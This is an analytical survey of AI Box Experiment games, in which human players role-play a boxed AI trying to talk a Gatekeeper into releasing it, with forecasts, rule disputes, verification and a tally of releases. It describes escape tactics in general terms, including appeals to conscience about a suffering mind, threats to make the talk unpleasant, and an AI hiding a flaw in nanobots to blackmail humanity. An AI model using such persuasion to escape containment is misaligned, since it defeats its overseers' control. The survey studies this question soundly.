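Readers asked whether SoundLogic still thought he had made the right decision. He first answered that he was not completely sure and was more interested in how he would feel in a week or so. Later, "after a fair bit of thought", he said he did not endorse the decision. He resisted the suggestion that it had been a momentary lapse, because the state of mind had "lasted quite a while". He suggested that Tuxedage had put him through a phase of wanting to let the AI out.

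The Gatekeeper's change of mind does not cancel the release. The rules require a knowing and voluntary decision at the time, and a real guard's regret a week after opening the box would come too late. But the change of mind is evidence against one explanation for why Gatekeepers give in, which is that they calmly decide a release would be good publicity for the dangers of AI. A Gatekeeper who had reasoned that way would have had little reason to disown the decision, although he might have come to see his reasoning as mistaken.

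SoundLogic's opinions about AI also changed substantially. Before the game, he thought an artificial general intelligence that only answered questions had a 30% chance of persuading him to release it and a 70% chance of persuading an average person. Afterwards he put both figures at 99% to 100%. He raised his estimate of the chance that anyone would build such a system this century from 40% to 60%. He explained that he had learned more from the game about how humans work and had a better idea of how Yudkowsky thinks, which made him think Yudkowsky was more likely to succeed.

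### Alexei's hold

After reading about SoundLogic's release, Alexei wrote, "It's not that hard to say no!" and offered to play against anyone who had already played as the AI. He required experience because he was fairly sure he would win and didn't want to waste his time.

Tuxedage hesitated because he knew Alexei a little, and his policy was to play only strangers. The money helped to change his mind. After the SoundLogic game he had announced a price of $150 per game and $150 more if he won, hoping to put people off, but so many wanted to play that he raised the amounts to $300 and $450. He accepted the two highest bidders, Alexei and a player who remains anonymous. Tuxedage says both agreed to "$300 to play, and $750" if he won, with the winnings going to MIRI. The $750 was probably the total of the $300 fee and the $450 for a win, so a Gatekeeper who released the AI would have paid $450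 more than one who didn't.

In the week and a half before the game, Alexei began to worry about loopholes. He feared that the AI player could announce a mathematical algorithm that compelled the Gatekeeper to open the box, and that the rules would then oblige him to obey. The standard rules already prevent this, because nothing in the backstory can force a release. He had better reason to worry that the AI player could invent a history in which the AI's makers had been impossibly careful about safety. He thought he might then feel bound to let the AI out.

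The players tried to write rules against this. In one version, the Gatekeeper had found the AI on a computer in the desert, so no competent organisation could vouch for it. The additions grew into what Tuxedage calls "a monstrous web of rules", and he finally agreed to a much simpler change that let the Gatekeeper, rather than the AI player, decide what was true in the game's world. The game otherwise followed the Tuxedage rules.

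The change let Alexei fully rebut any argument based on facts. If the AI said that 150,000 people would die for each day it stayed in the box, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody dies. He could also declare that the AI's makers had ignored safety, so it was almost certainly dangerous. Under this change, an AI player can still appeal to the Gatekeeper's values and feelings, but loses most of the control over the story that the standard rules give the AI player.

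The game lasted exactly two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. Alexei did not release the AI, though he said he had come close a couple of times, even with the rule change. He praised Tuxedage's approach as clever and original, and said Tuxedage had at least defeated his overconfidence. Before the game, he had put his chance of losing at 2% because he could not think of an argument that would persuade him. Afterwards he called this "a very bad way of estimating probability". Tuxedage had put his own chance of winning at 90%.

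Both forecasts came before the rule change. Alexei was convinced that he would have lost under the original rules. Tuxedage called agreeing to the change a mistake, but wrote that he had expected it to reduce his chances only marginally and had believed he could still win. He put more blame on misjudging Alexei's personality. He had assumed that knowing Alexei would be an advantage, but found that Alexei also knew how Tuxedage worked.

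Tuxedage also regretted having no overtime. Alexei had another commitment and left as soon as the agreed time was over. Tuxedage still had material prepared and thought he would plausibly have won with more time, so he decided to play in future only with Gatekeepers who had at least four hours free. This is sensible planning for an AI player, but his belief that more time would have helped is hard to check, and MixedNuts had apparently held out for six hours.

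Both players described the game in their own words and agree about the result. The loser's account and the winner's thanks are reasonable evidence that the game took place, although Tuxedage doesn't mention anyone else who read its log.

### The anonymous Gatekeeper's hold

The other high bidder played for the same money under the Tuxedage rules, without Alexei's change. He wanted to confirm that the game was trivial for him to win and to understand why anyone had failed. He put the chance of a release at less than 1%, while Tuxedage put it at 85%.

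This Gatekeeper had read Tuxedage's earlier reports and knew how much the games relied on scripts, so he planned to steer the conversation towards subjects he had already decided not to take seriously. He also deceived Tuxedage about how he was responding. Tuxedage had assumed that only the AI player would prepare, and by the time he began to see what was happening, halfway through the game, he had used much of his material on the wrong approaches. He called this player the hardest Gatekeeper he had faced.

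The plan worked for a long time, until Tuxedage found a way to make the Gatekeeper care about the discussion. The Gatekeeper stressed that this broke no rules and was nothing like a real threat. He then had to think about the arguments, and said there was a significant possibility that he would let the AI out. He recognised what Tuxedage was doing "just before it was too late". He thought there was a large chance he would have given in if Tuxedage had published less about his earlier games.

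The game lasted five hours and ran to 17,000 words, or about 3,400 words an hour, compared with about 5,200 in Alexei's game. The lower rate is consistent with the AI player failing to keep up the pace that had worked on SoundLogic, although tired players would also type more slowly. The extra hours were overtime, which Tuxedage used deliberately. Once he saw that he had been tricked, he said things he thought the Gatekeeper would be unable to walk away from.

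Because one player was anonymous, Tuxedage expected people to doubt that the game was real. Alexei read the log and confirmed that the game had happened and that both players had followed the rules and the spirit of the experiment. Alexei had just beaten Tuxedage, so he didn't need to protect his own record by exaggerating how well Tuxedage played. As with MixedNuts, though, the witness was a former opponent whom Tuxedage had chosen.

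Both defeats hurt Tuxedage badly, and some of the tactics he devised also disgusted him. He raised his price to $3,000 to play and another $3,000 for a win, and hoped nobody would pay it.

### How good the forecasts were

Both Tuxedage and the Gatekeepers were confident of winning before they played. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance of beating Alexei and an 85% chance of beating the anonymous player, but he lost both games. If those estimates had been accurate and the games independent, he would have lost both only 1.5% of the time (0.10 × 0.15). The rule change partly explains why his first forecast was wrong, but it doesn't explain the second.

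The three Gatekeepers' forecasts were better for two games and poor for the other. If we count "less than 1%" as 1%, their forecasts imply about a 4% chance of at least one release in the three games using SoundLogic's first estimate, or 13% using his second. One Gatekeeper released the AI, and the other two said they had come close to doing so. Three games are a small sample, and one could easily have gone the other way. Still, the forecasts suggest that people who have not faced a prepared AI player underestimate the risk, and that Tuxedage overestimated his chances after a single win.

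After playing, all three Gatekeepers thought Tuxedage would usually beat an average person. SoundLogic and the anonymous Gatekeeper put his chances at 90%, and Alexei put them at 80%. Nobody had tested this, and Tuxedage had won only one of three games against people who had read about the game and chosen to play it. The three had also paid to play. Tuxedage wondered whether he had won by luck and impressed his Gatekeepers through "post-purchase rationalization", the habit of deciding that something was good because one has already bought it.

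Tuxedage noticed another limit, which matters more for the dispute that began the game. Yudkowsky had looked for Gatekeepers who could not imagine losing even to a transhuman AI, but most of Tuxedage's opponents could. Before playing, Alexei gave a question-answering general AI a 99% chance of beating him, the anonymous player said 50%, and SoundLogic said 30%. They disagreed with Tuxedage about whether a human could do it. A release by one of them is therefore evidence about human persuasion, but they did not hold the position that Yudkowsky meant the game to refute. Tuxedage wrote that he was not sure he had changed anything.

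### Two later wins and the record of three and three

When Tuxedage published *I played the AI Box Experiment again! (and lost both games)* on 27 September 2013, he had played the AI four times and won once. He called these his "four (and hopefully last) games", but in a later addition he reported winning "a second game", against another player who did not want to be named, and put his record at three wins and three losses.

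His total of three could cover his games in both roles, including his win as Gatekeeper over Fjoelsvider. If it covers only his games as the AI, there would have to be a third release, in addition to those by the anonymous player and SoundLogic.

| What the record counts | Wins | Losses | Result as AI player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in both roles | Fjoelsvider, SoundLogic, second anonymous player | MixedNuts, Alexei, first anonymous player | 2 releases in 5 games |
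| Games as AI player only | SoundLogic, DEA7TH, second anonymous player | MixedNuts, Alexei, first anonymous player | 3 releases in 6 games |

A commenter on Tuxedage's report on the SoundLogic game wrote that they had played against DEA7TH over Skype and "won as AI". The comment follows an offer from somebody who wanted to be a Gatekeeper, thought they were very unlikely to lose, and promised to help the AI player by sharing information about their own personality. The comment begins with "Updates:", as does a line that Tuxedage added to his reply to Alexei in the same discussion. Its style and position both suggest that Tuxedage wrote it, though neither would be conclusive alone.

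On 5 September 2013, Tuxedage wrote that he had played two more games since January and won both, a count that plainly included his win as Gatekeeper. His record was then one win and one loss as the AI, or two wins and one loss in both roles together. On 30 December he added that he had "lost two more AI box experiments, and won two more", and gave his record as three wins and three losses. That total appears to count only his games as the AI, since including both roles would make it four wins and three losses.

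The wording of the other announcement also fits. The "second game" would be the second he won after his two September defeats, with DEA7TH as the first. It could also mean his second release ever, after SoundLogic, which is the best argument for two in five. His habit in September of counting the Gatekeeper win slightly supports that reading. But it would require that he left Fjoelsvider out when he wrote that he had won two more games, then counted Fjoelsvider in the total. It would also require that someone else beat DEA7TH.

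If Tuxedage beat DEA7TH, his total of three wins must exclude the game he played as Gatekeeper, since including it would give him four. The evidence favours three releases in six games as the AI player, and four wins in seven games overall.

The two releases that raise Tuxedage's record from one win in four games to three in six have the least support, and they rest on his word in a way that SoundLogic's release does not. Neither game has a reported length or stake, an account from the Gatekeeper, or a named person who read the log. It isn't clear whether the Skype game was typed or spoken. Tuxedage blamed his loss to the first anonymous player partly on having published too much, which may explain why he said so little about the games that followed.

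## Games reported by other players, from 2002 to the present

Other people began reporting games within weeks of Yudkowsky's announcement. Apart from Tuxedage's, most of these are single games that one of the players wrote up on LessWrong, and the AI usually stayed in the box. The main exceptions are a series of releases in 2002, a release in 2015 with a mostly public log, and a release in 2024 that the losing Gatekeeper described.

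### The series on SL4 in July 2002

The first person after Yudkowsky to report winning as the AI posted on the SL4 mailing list in July 2002, the month Yudkowsky published his rules. This was possibly Justin Corwin, another member of the list. Two later discussions mention the post, but neither names its author or gives the number of games.

In *The AI Box Experiment*, Byzantine Laser told a forum for the science-fiction role-playing game *Eclipse Phase* about Yudkowsky's first two games. A member called Arenamontanus replied with a link to the SL4 message, which he described as "a sequel involving some other guy". Arenamontanus wrote that Yudkowsky is hard to beat in a discussion even when wrong, so it mattered that someone else had succeeded too.

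The other discussion is in the comments under Tuxedage's report on the SoundLogic game. A reader remembered a series of games by one person but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". As the reader recalled it, the Gatekeepers probably all came from outside the LessWrong community. One, a fundamentalist Christian woman, said the whole field of AI was immoral and refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. She did not let the AI out, but all the other Gatekeepers did.

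A second reader replied with a link to the same SL4 message and suggested that the first had read it. That may be right, but the first reader remembered the player as a blogger, which doesn't quite fit a post to a mailing list. The only point common to both discussions is that somebody other than Yudkowsky reported winning. The details about the length of the series, the outsiders and the religious refusal all come from one person's memory, eleven years later.

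If the memory is accurate, the series differed from Yudkowsky's games in that the player tried several kinds of AI, including completely honest ones and possibly some less intelligent than a human. The "UnFriendly" ones, whose goals conflict with human interests, got out faster on average, although a Gatekeeper worried about the consequences should have resisted them longer. This may be because the player could lie when playing them, or because the Gatekeepers did not take the danger very seriously.

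Outsiders are more like the average person than SL4 members were. But they probably had no position on boxing to defend, so their decisions to let the AI out would not refute the claim Yudkowsky set out to test.

The woman's religious refusal broke the standard rules only if she stopped talking altogether before the minimum time was up. The rules allowed her to refuse to discuss that one subject.

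On 6 July Yudkowsky wrote that there had been two games so far, both his own. Unless he had missed some, the other player played the whole series between then and the end of the month.

A member of the *Eclipse Phase* forum, gambler1650, doubted that any of the games were authentic. Arenamontanus replied that he knew some of the people involved and found them very sincere, but conceded that readers would now have to judge his own credibility. He was vouching mainly for Yudkowsky. The case for the SL4 series being authentic is weaker, because no Gatekeeper from it is known by name or has publicly admitted to losing.

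### The call for players in 2008

Yudkowsky had stopped playing by 2008, but some readers of his essay that year thought the game no longer sounded so impossible, and he invited them to try it. He wrote that he would not play again "unless Larry Page wants to try it for a million dollars or something" (Page is a co-founder of Google). Plenty of people wanted to be the Gatekeeper, but he was looking for people willing to play the AI, especially anyone who thought they could win.

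He asked would-be Gatekeepers whether they believed that no human-level mind could persuade them, and whether they believed that even a transhuman AI could not. Players were to agree in advance on any bet and on whether to publish the log. He also asked them to announce every game before playing it, so that people would have "some notion of the statistics". Announcing a game makes it harder to leave the result unreported if it is dull or embarrassing.

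He added that anyone who wanted to puncture his mystique would do better if both players were verifiably real people.

AI players have remained scarce. In September 2013 a reader of Tuxedage's report, who had offered several times to be a Gatekeeper "to no avail", complained that there were too few AIs and too many Gatekeepers. The reader expected to be a decent Gatekeeper and a terrible AI, and most people probably expect the same of themselves. The AI player has to prepare, do most of the work and expect to lose, while a Gatekeeper needs no plan except to refuse.

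In the comments under *AI Box Role Plays*, by lessdazed, a LessWrong member called Sly offered to take on several challengers, with karma (the site's points for well-liked comments) or money at stake. Sly put the chance of losing at much less than 1% against a human and less than 1% against a superintelligence. Yudkowsky had looked for opponents with this belief. The only person who accepted Sly's offer never appeared, although Sly repeatedly stayed up until 2 a.m. over about two weeks.

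Sly's approach may have put people off. Sly promised to read everything the AI player wrote but also spoke of "trolling the whole time", and thought this made the game trivially easy. In the same discussion, a would-be AI player demanded that the Gatekeeper commit to behaving like an actual guard. The player argued that a real guard could open the box if the consequences were good enough, whereas someone who only wants to win will ignore all consequences within the game. When a would-be Gatekeeper quoted the rule that allows flat refusal, the AI player withdrew and said that somebody else had offered to be "a better sport".

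Both had a point. The standard rules clearly permit stubbornness, and a sensible organisation would want a stubborn guard. But it is tedious to spend two hours trying to persuade someone who has announced that they won't consider the arguments. AI players who can choose their opponents will tend to pick Gatekeepers who engage with the story, and those Gatekeepers may also be easier to persuade.

### Holds on LessWrong

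The table lists later games in which at least one player's name is known, plus one game that its AI player described in detail.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Date | Rules | Money | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MileyCyrus | Dorikka | 2012 | Standard | None known | Two-hour minimum | Hold |
| lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | 22 January, probably 2012 | Standard | None (25 karma points at stake) | Unknown | Hold |
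| Unknown | MixedNuts | After January 2013 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hold |
| Unnamed | Anonymous | Unknown, after Tuxedage's games | Standard | None known | 2 hours 20 minutes | Hold |
| pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Spring 2015 | Tuxedage | None | 2 hours 32 minutes | Release |
| Double | DaemonicSigil | By 2024 | Apparently Tuxedage | None | 2.5 hours planned | Hold (AI player conceded) |
| Ra | datawitch | 2024 | Standard, with small changes | None | About four hours | Release |

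Dorikka (2012) published the conversation from the first of these games in *AI Box Log*. MileyCyrus played an oracle AI, whose only job is to answer questions. Before they began, MileyCyrus said they were not playing "to 'win' or 'lose'" and wanted to see what would happen if such a system existed.

Within three minutes Dorikka, the gatekeeper, asked MileyCyrus, the AI, whether it was provably safe, and MileyCyrus said no. Dorikka replied that this saved them both some time. MileyCyrus offered winning lottery numbers and skipped the story ahead by a week, but Dorikka had not used them. After half an hour Dorikka agreed that building an unsafe oracle was a dumb idea, and MileyCyrus complained that they had wasted 15 minutes.

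MileyCyrus then restarted the story as a safe AI. Dorikka asked why, if its makers were satisfied that it was safe, they had put it in a box and asked a stranger to decide. MileyCyrus had no good answer. The standard rules allowed MileyCyrus to invent a better history for the AI, but that is hard to do while typing quickly, and MileyCyrus noted how slowly the game was going.

Later MileyCyrus told Dorikka that refusing every answer from the AI would be a "pyrrhic victory", because it would only show that an oracle AI was useless, which MileyCyrus took to be Yudkowsky's point in designing the game. Dorikka then accepted the lottery money but refused a cure for cancer as too complicated to check. MileyCyrus had the guard fired for this and asked Dorikka to play the replacement, but the AI never got out.

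Readers repeated the argument in the comments. One felt that the Gatekeeper had not quite honoured the spirit of the exercise, because a guard who won't use the AI's answers is admitting that the box is not enough. Another quoted the rule on flat refusal. The argument is a good objection to boxing as a policy, but it does not affect the result of the game. The log is poor evidence of what a determined AI player could do, since MileyCyrus was not trying especially hard to win.

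One commenter mentioned their own game, with a player called glutamatergic as the AI. It was much shorter than Dorikka's and, in the commenter's view, slightly less impressive. The commenter didn't give the result, but the description suggests that the AI was not released. Polymathwannabe, a LessWrong member, took part in another game with a public log, in which the AI stayed in the box. Readers who discussed that log could not remember a public log of a game the Gatekeeper had lost. One suggested that Gatekeepers who win publish their logs to brag, while AI players who win keep theirs private to protect their methods.

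lessdazed planned a whole series as the AI and announced it in advance, much as Yudkowsky had asked. The first game was against Normal_Anomaly, with 50 karma at stake. Readers were to pay the winner and fine the loser by voting on their comments. The AI remained in the box, and both players reported this, but they agreed to halve the wager because the ending had depended on facts that they had not settled beforehand.

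Normal_Anomaly called the session inconclusive, but it counts as a hold because Normal_Anomaly never released the AI. Normal_Anomaly advised future players to agree before the conversation starts on how the AI came to exist, how much it knows about its origin, and how likely the Gatekeeper thinks it is to be friendly.

Normal_Anomaly won this game as Gatekeeper but came away less confident in boxing. Before the game, Normal_Anomaly was more than 80% sure that no human could win against them and more than 30% sure that no transhuman AI could. Afterwards, they were 85% sure about humans, given a plausible backstory agreed in advance, but less than 10% sure about a transhuman AI. "If the game had been real, there's a good chance I'd have lost," Normal_Anomaly wrote. They also called the whole idea of boxing stupid and asked what anyone would learn by talking to the AI that they could not learn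 from its source code.

MixedNuts, one of the few Gatekeepers to hold out against a prepared AI player, did so against Tuxedage in January 2013 and later won a second game as Gatekeeper. The AI player, rules and length of the second game are unknown.

*I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* is an AI player's account of losing to an anonymous Gatekeeper after 2 hours and 20 minutes. The Gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucracy, answering the AI's suggestions by saying that the law no longer allowed such tests, or that the Gatekeeper would have to check with a colleague, who would then send back a question. The AI player estimated that this made everything take three times as long.

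By the end, the AI had still won access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and continuous video from mobile phone users. It also had nanobots (microscopic robots) of its own design in the atmosphere, released after the Gatekeeper's engineers had checked them. The AI player accepted that this would amount to an escape in real life, but it did not count in the game because the Gatekeeper had never decided to let the AI go.

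One reader argued that the AI could have hidden a flaw in the nanobots and then blackmailed humanity into releasing it. Another did not believe that an AI could slip whatever it wanted past competent engineers. Either way, the Gatekeeper's win is not good evidence that a box would be secure. It is the clearest known case of a Gatekeeper winning while giving away most of what the box was meant to protect.

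The Gatekeeper found the game uninteresting and did not write an account. The AI player had put off playing for three years and was pleased just to have tried. They had already found an opponent for the following weekend, but there is no known report of that game.

Another AI player, Double, advertised on LessWrong for a Gatekeeper and received plenty of offers. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double recounts planning to make the conversation sound so unpleasant that the Gatekeeper would rather give in than continue. This was a bluff, as Double had only written a warning and was not willing to carry out the threat.

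DaemonicSigil, the first person to volunteer, answered the warning with "Acknowledged." Double, playing the AI, had almost nothing else prepared and eventually conceded after playing on for a while. No money was involved. A commenter said that the players had asked them to witness the game, and offered to answer questions, so this gatekeeper win has better outside support than many of the reported games in which the AI was let out.

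DaemonicSigil guessed that the same approach would beat 15% of LessWrong members and 20% of the general population. At 15%, an AI player would need six or seven games on average to be released once (1 ÷ 0.15 is about 6.7). Double noticed this and decided not to play six more. A reader objected that a real guard would turn away and have the AI shut down. Double agreed that the plan went against the spirit of the game and said the aim had been to win.

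A published log by a player called Khoth raises the same problem. One reader of a later game thought Khoth's method had "apparently won once", but called it degenerate. Someone who seems to have been Khoth replied that it had not won, unless someone more secretive had used the same idea. Without that correction, players might have kept repeating the report of a win.

### A release that Tuxedage had missed

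In September 2013 Tuxedage told Alexei that, as far as he knew, only he and Yudkowsky had ever won as the AI, out of "many many" games. He asked readers to prove him wrong. He later added to his comment a link with the words "The only other AI victory".

The description suggests a single game rather than the long series on SL4, although another reader linked to that series in the same discussion. Tuxedage had published his own rules only that month, so an earlier game would presumably have used the standard ones. Two years later, pinkgothic looked for previous wins by AI players. Besides Yudkowsky's and Tuxedage's, they knew of only one, reported in a comment thread by a user who had since become anonymous, and this may be the same game. The Gatekeeper, stake and length are unknown, so the win shows little except that people who followed the game closely could overlook one.

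### pinkgothic's release, 2015

In 2015, a win for the AI finally came with a public log. In *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, pinkgothic (2015) describes winning as the AI against a Gatekeeper called Tarwedge. The two had played text-based role-playing games together for several years. For this game they followed the Tuxedage rules, with no money at stake.

pinkgothic was not a member of LessWrong at the time and expected to lose. They had become curious after reading the rules, because they felt sure that they would fail as a Gatekeeper without knowing how it would happen. They arranged to play both roles, but the game with pinkgothic as Gatekeeper never took place. To prepare for the AI's role, they drafted an order for their arguments about a day in advance and furnished a closet with pillows, a lamp and a bottle of Coke so that they could play from inside a box of their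 own.

Tarwedge wanted to test his conviction. He put pinkgothic's chance of winning at 0%, since he meant to keep the AI in by any means. But he gave a real question-answering AI a 25% chance of persuading him and an 80% chance of persuading an average person, and after the game he raised these figures to 90% and 100%. He also thought pinkgothic would beat an average person 75% of the time.

For most of the game Tarwedge kept pinkgothic busy with questions, and he later said he was trying to run down the clock. pinkgothic twice thought they had ruined their chances, once by revealing their main argument too early. In hindsight they thought the early reveal had helped, because the argument was no longer a shock when they returned to it. The argument appealed to the Gatekeeper's conscience and concerned what confinement would be like for a mind that could suffer. Near the end Tarwedge felt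 that he had run out of reasons to keep the AI in, or could no longer get back to them, and he let it out.

At 16:48, pinkgothic had announced that if the clock reached 19:18 without a release, "I lose". By pinkgothic's account, the release came after two hours and 32 minutes, which is two minutes too late if the count starts at 16:48. Tarwedge wrote in a private message at 19:21 that he "did not think to check clock".

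On a strict reading of what pinkgothic said, the AI had already lost, but the rules they were using allow overtime, and the conversation had started a couple of minutes late. It still seems fair to count the release, because Tarwedge made the decision knowingly and never claimed that the time had run out first. Unlike McFadzean, though, he seems not to have chosen overtime, and the result might have been different if he had checked the clock.

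This game is better documented than any other known release. The players published their discussion of the rules, most of the conversation and the messages they exchanged afterwards. pinkgothic had forgotten to save the conversation, and Tarwedge's copy has a gap because his computer restarted. The players rebuilt the missing part from memory soon after the game. At 18:30 the computer had displayed a warning that it would restart in 13 minutes, so the gap probably falls in the last 40 minutes, when Tarwedge was changing his mind.

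A colleague of pinkgothic's called pixie, a member of LessWrong, reviewed the game as a third party and judged it a proper win. Her one reservation was about the setting, which pinkgothic had proposed and Tarwedge had accepted before they played. In it, the Gatekeeper was the head of the project, and his competent staff completely trusted him to decide whether the AI was a threat. She thought this implied some trust in the people who had built the AI. She doubted that it had decided the game, but she and pinkgothic both came to think that the rules should supply a neutral setting. Alexei had worried about the same advantage in 2013, when he insisted on controlling the backstory.

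The players' role-playing hobby may have mattered more. pinkgothic noticed afterwards that Tarwedge had been "actively playing the role of the Gatekeeper", which made it hard for him to drop out of character. Yudkowsky had warned in 2002 that "the dynamics of roleplaying are different", and pinkgothic was open about this. The two had spent years building stories together, often about miserable characters, so they were practised at treating invented suffering as if it mattered, which is a weakness in a Gatekeeper.

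Readers reacted to the published log much as Yudkowsky had predicted when he refused to release his own. In the most popular comment, a user called entirelyuseless wrote that they would never do what this Gatekeeper did if they were concerned about an unfriendly AI. But they found the log very convincing about what other people would do when talking to something that seemed sentient and not obviously evil. Another reader, lmm, wrote that they still did not believe the result, but accepted that this game, unlike the secret ones, seemed to be real. Yudkowsky did not object to the publication. pinkgothic had assumed that he opposed publishing such accounts and, after exchanging emails with him, apologised for misrepresenting his views.

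pinkgothic was shaking after the game and spent several days feeling like a fraud. They came to think that they had won with an excellent approach and poor delivery, "by chance, not skill". They did not expect the approach to work on everyone and said that they would probably never play again.

### datawitch's loss to Ra, 2024

*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes the most recent known release. In it, a software engineer using the name datawitch recounts playing the Gatekeeper against Ra, who proposed the game. At first datawitch thought the game would be a waste of time, believing the Gatekeeper could not lose, but agreed to play after realising that Ra expected to win.

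The two lived together, but they played from separate rooms over the chat service Discord and had no other contact during the game. They used the standard rules with a few changes, all of which datawitch listed. There was no handicap, because $20 meant nothing to datawitch and a sum large enough to matter would have been too much for Ra. They did not announce the game publicly, although datawitch told a few friends and had agreed with Ra to post about it afterwards.

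datawitch did not prepare but said that they had played to win. The plan was to refuse stubbornly, and if necessary to admit that Ra was right and still say no. It failed after about four hours. datawitch had won on time at the two-hour mark and could have stopped there. When a reader called continuing a strategic mistake, datawitch agreed, but replied that whether you still want to win after two hours is "kind of the entire point of a persuasion game".

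The loser gave this account promptly, as the standard rules require. Nobody else is known to have read the log. Ra knew the Gatekeeper far better than most opponents would. datawitch mentioned this advantage and thought a real AI could have it too, if it had read someone's private messages to their friends. Few games have tested whether knowing the Gatekeeper helps, though Tuxedage knew Alexei a little and still lost to him.

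Some readers wondered whether Ra had merely persuaded datawitch to say that the AI had got out. One suggested that a trusted person read the log and publicly answer a couple of questions, such as whether there had been a real-world bribe and whether the Gatekeeper had given in to draw attention to AI safety. MixedNuts had done something similar for SoundLogic's game. datawitch preferred to keep the secrecy rule because they had said many things in the conversation that they wouldn't want on LessWrong. They also thought the game would have gone differently without privacy.

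datawitch was already sure before playing that a superintelligence could get out, so the release overturned only a belief about human persuasion. Asked whether the same methods would work a second time, datawitch answered yes, and faster. Ra had not threatened to be disgusting, as Double did, and datawitch thought that the weakness Ra had exploited was at least common. Nobody has tested this on another Gatekeeper, as far as anyone has reported.

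People who had won as Gatekeepers without publishing anything also commented on the post. One had beaten a friend "with ease" in about 2015. Another mentioned an earlier win and suspected that other Gatekeepers also kept quiet about results they had expected. An undefeated Gatekeeper had made a similar remark under *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*. These commenters were reporting their own wins and didn't name their opponents, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a loser's report, but nothing in them is surprising.

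Several readers offered to bet that they would keep the AI in the box. The largest offer was at ten to one, with stakes from $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000 up to $100,000 against $10,000, and a member of the community as referee. An AI player who could get out more than one time in eleven would profit on average. The reader who made the offer predicted that nobody would accept, and there is no sign that anyone did. A second reader then offered similar odds.

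The lack of takers suggests that very few people are confident they could win against a stranger who is determined to refuse and would lose a great deal by giving in. It does not show that they would fail, since many people would not risk $1,000 on a single game even at good odds.

### Variants and trials with language models

Some people have changed the game so much that their results do not belong with the others. Michaelos, a LessWrong member who wanted to get a feel for the situation, played a weakened AI against several Gatekeepers. The AI had problems such as a lack of electrical power, and it was unclear what would count as a win, since a Gatekeeper could repair it and still leave it in the box. Michaelos reported that nobody had let out even a depowered fragment of it. These games were informal and gave the Gatekeepers little reason to take any risk, even with an AI that could hardly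 function.

In another variant, *AI box*, the AI has one message to avoid being destroyed. Readers wrote messages in the comments and others replied as the guard, sometimes with just "AI DESTROYED". One guard rejected a claim of friendliness because the rules did not allow anyone to inspect the AI's code. Surviving does not let the AI out, so no result here is a release. Yudkowsky suggested a related version in which the Gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any moment and has told friends that he or she will do so immediately. He thought he would have a decent chance against someone who believed in boxing, but had not played it.

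Language models have also taken both roles. In one recreation of the game, Anthropic's model Claude plays "Alex", a superintelligence that wants to leave a contained facility, and a human plays an investigator who talks to it. In a second version they swap roles, and the human tries to persuade Claude. Claude is instructed to consider first whether it is in a test or in real use.

In these trials, the investigator may not know or suspect that Alex wants to get out, whereas a Gatekeeper in the human games knows this from the start and has usually promised to refuse. If Claude played the investigator and released Alex, that would be evidence about how the model responds to persuasion and role-play instructions, but it would be little evidence about whether a human guard could hold out.

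## Counting the games: what the tally is and how far it can be trusted

Players have reported at least 20 games with a clear result since 2002. The Gatekeeper released the AI in eight of them (40%) and kept it in the box in the other 12. That count leaves out one series from 2002 that had more games than all the others combined. Including it could raise the release rate above 70%, depending on its results.

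### Which games count

The table below includes a game if two humans played it, someone reported the result, and at least one player is known by a name, a pseudonym or a published account of the game. Only a release counts as success.

These rules exclude the trials with language models and Michaelos's games with a weakened AI, where nobody had settled what would count as a win. They also exclude the game against glutamatergic, because nobody reported the result, and the release that Tuxedage had missed, because neither player's name survives.

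One row may stand for two games. Khoth published the log of a hold, and Polymathwannabe took part in a hold whose log is also public. These could be the same game, so the table counts them once. The row's date comes from pinkgothic, who found a discussion of Khoth's log in a LessWrong thread from the summer of 2014.

| Year | AI player | Gatekeeper | Result | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
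| 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | Release | Both players |
| 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | Release | Both players |
| 2002–2008 | Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Release | Both players |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Hold | Both players |
| By 2008 | Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Hold | Loser only |
| 2012 | MileyCyrus | Dorikka | Hold | Published log |
| Probably 2012 | lessdazed | Normal_Anomaly | Hold | Both players |
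| 2013 | Tuxedage | MixedNuts | Hold | Both players |
| 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Hold | Winner only |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Release | Third party |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | Hold | Both players |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Hold | Third party |
| 2013 | Tuxedage (probably) | DEA7TH | Release | Winner only |
| 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | Release | Winner only |
| 2013 or later | Unknown | MixedNuts | Hold | Winner only |
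| 2013 or later | Unnamed | Anonymous | Hold | Loser only |
| By 2014 | Khoth | Possibly Polymathwannabe | Hold | Published log |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | Release | Third party |
| By 2022 | Double | DaemonicSigil | Hold | Third party |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | Release | Loser only |

Other reasonable counting rules would give slightly different totals. Counting only games in which both players have a name or pseudonym would leave 15 games, with seven releases (47%). Adding the release that Tuxedage had missed to the full tally would give nine releases in 21 games (43%).

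It is harder to decide whether to count three commenters who mentioned winning as Gatekeeper. They arguably qualify, since they wrote under pseudonyms and stated a result, but none of them named an opponent and one didn't say how many games he had played. MixedNuts's second win is reported in almost as little detail, though his first game is well documented. Counting one Gatekeeper win for each commenter would lower the AI's win rate to eight in 23 (35%).

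### How well the results are confirmed

The best evidence is a published log or a third party who read or watched the game. Six games have one or the other, and two of them ended in a release. In seven more, both players confirmed the result, and three of those were releases. In the remaining seven, only one player reported the result, and three of those were releases.

Confirmation by both players makes it unlikely that one of them invented the game, but they could still have agreed on a story. In the forum discussion that Byzantine Laser started, gambler1650 said that the two players' statements should not count as proof, since they could be one person with two accounts or two people who had agreed to pretend. That is too strict for Yudkowsky's games, because Shulman and McFadzean were known people with reputations of their own, but it is a fairer objection to a game between two pseudonyms.

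A third party who reads the log can check that a conversation took place and followed the rules. They can't easily tell whether the players staged it, but staging several hours of argument takes much more work than sending a false email.

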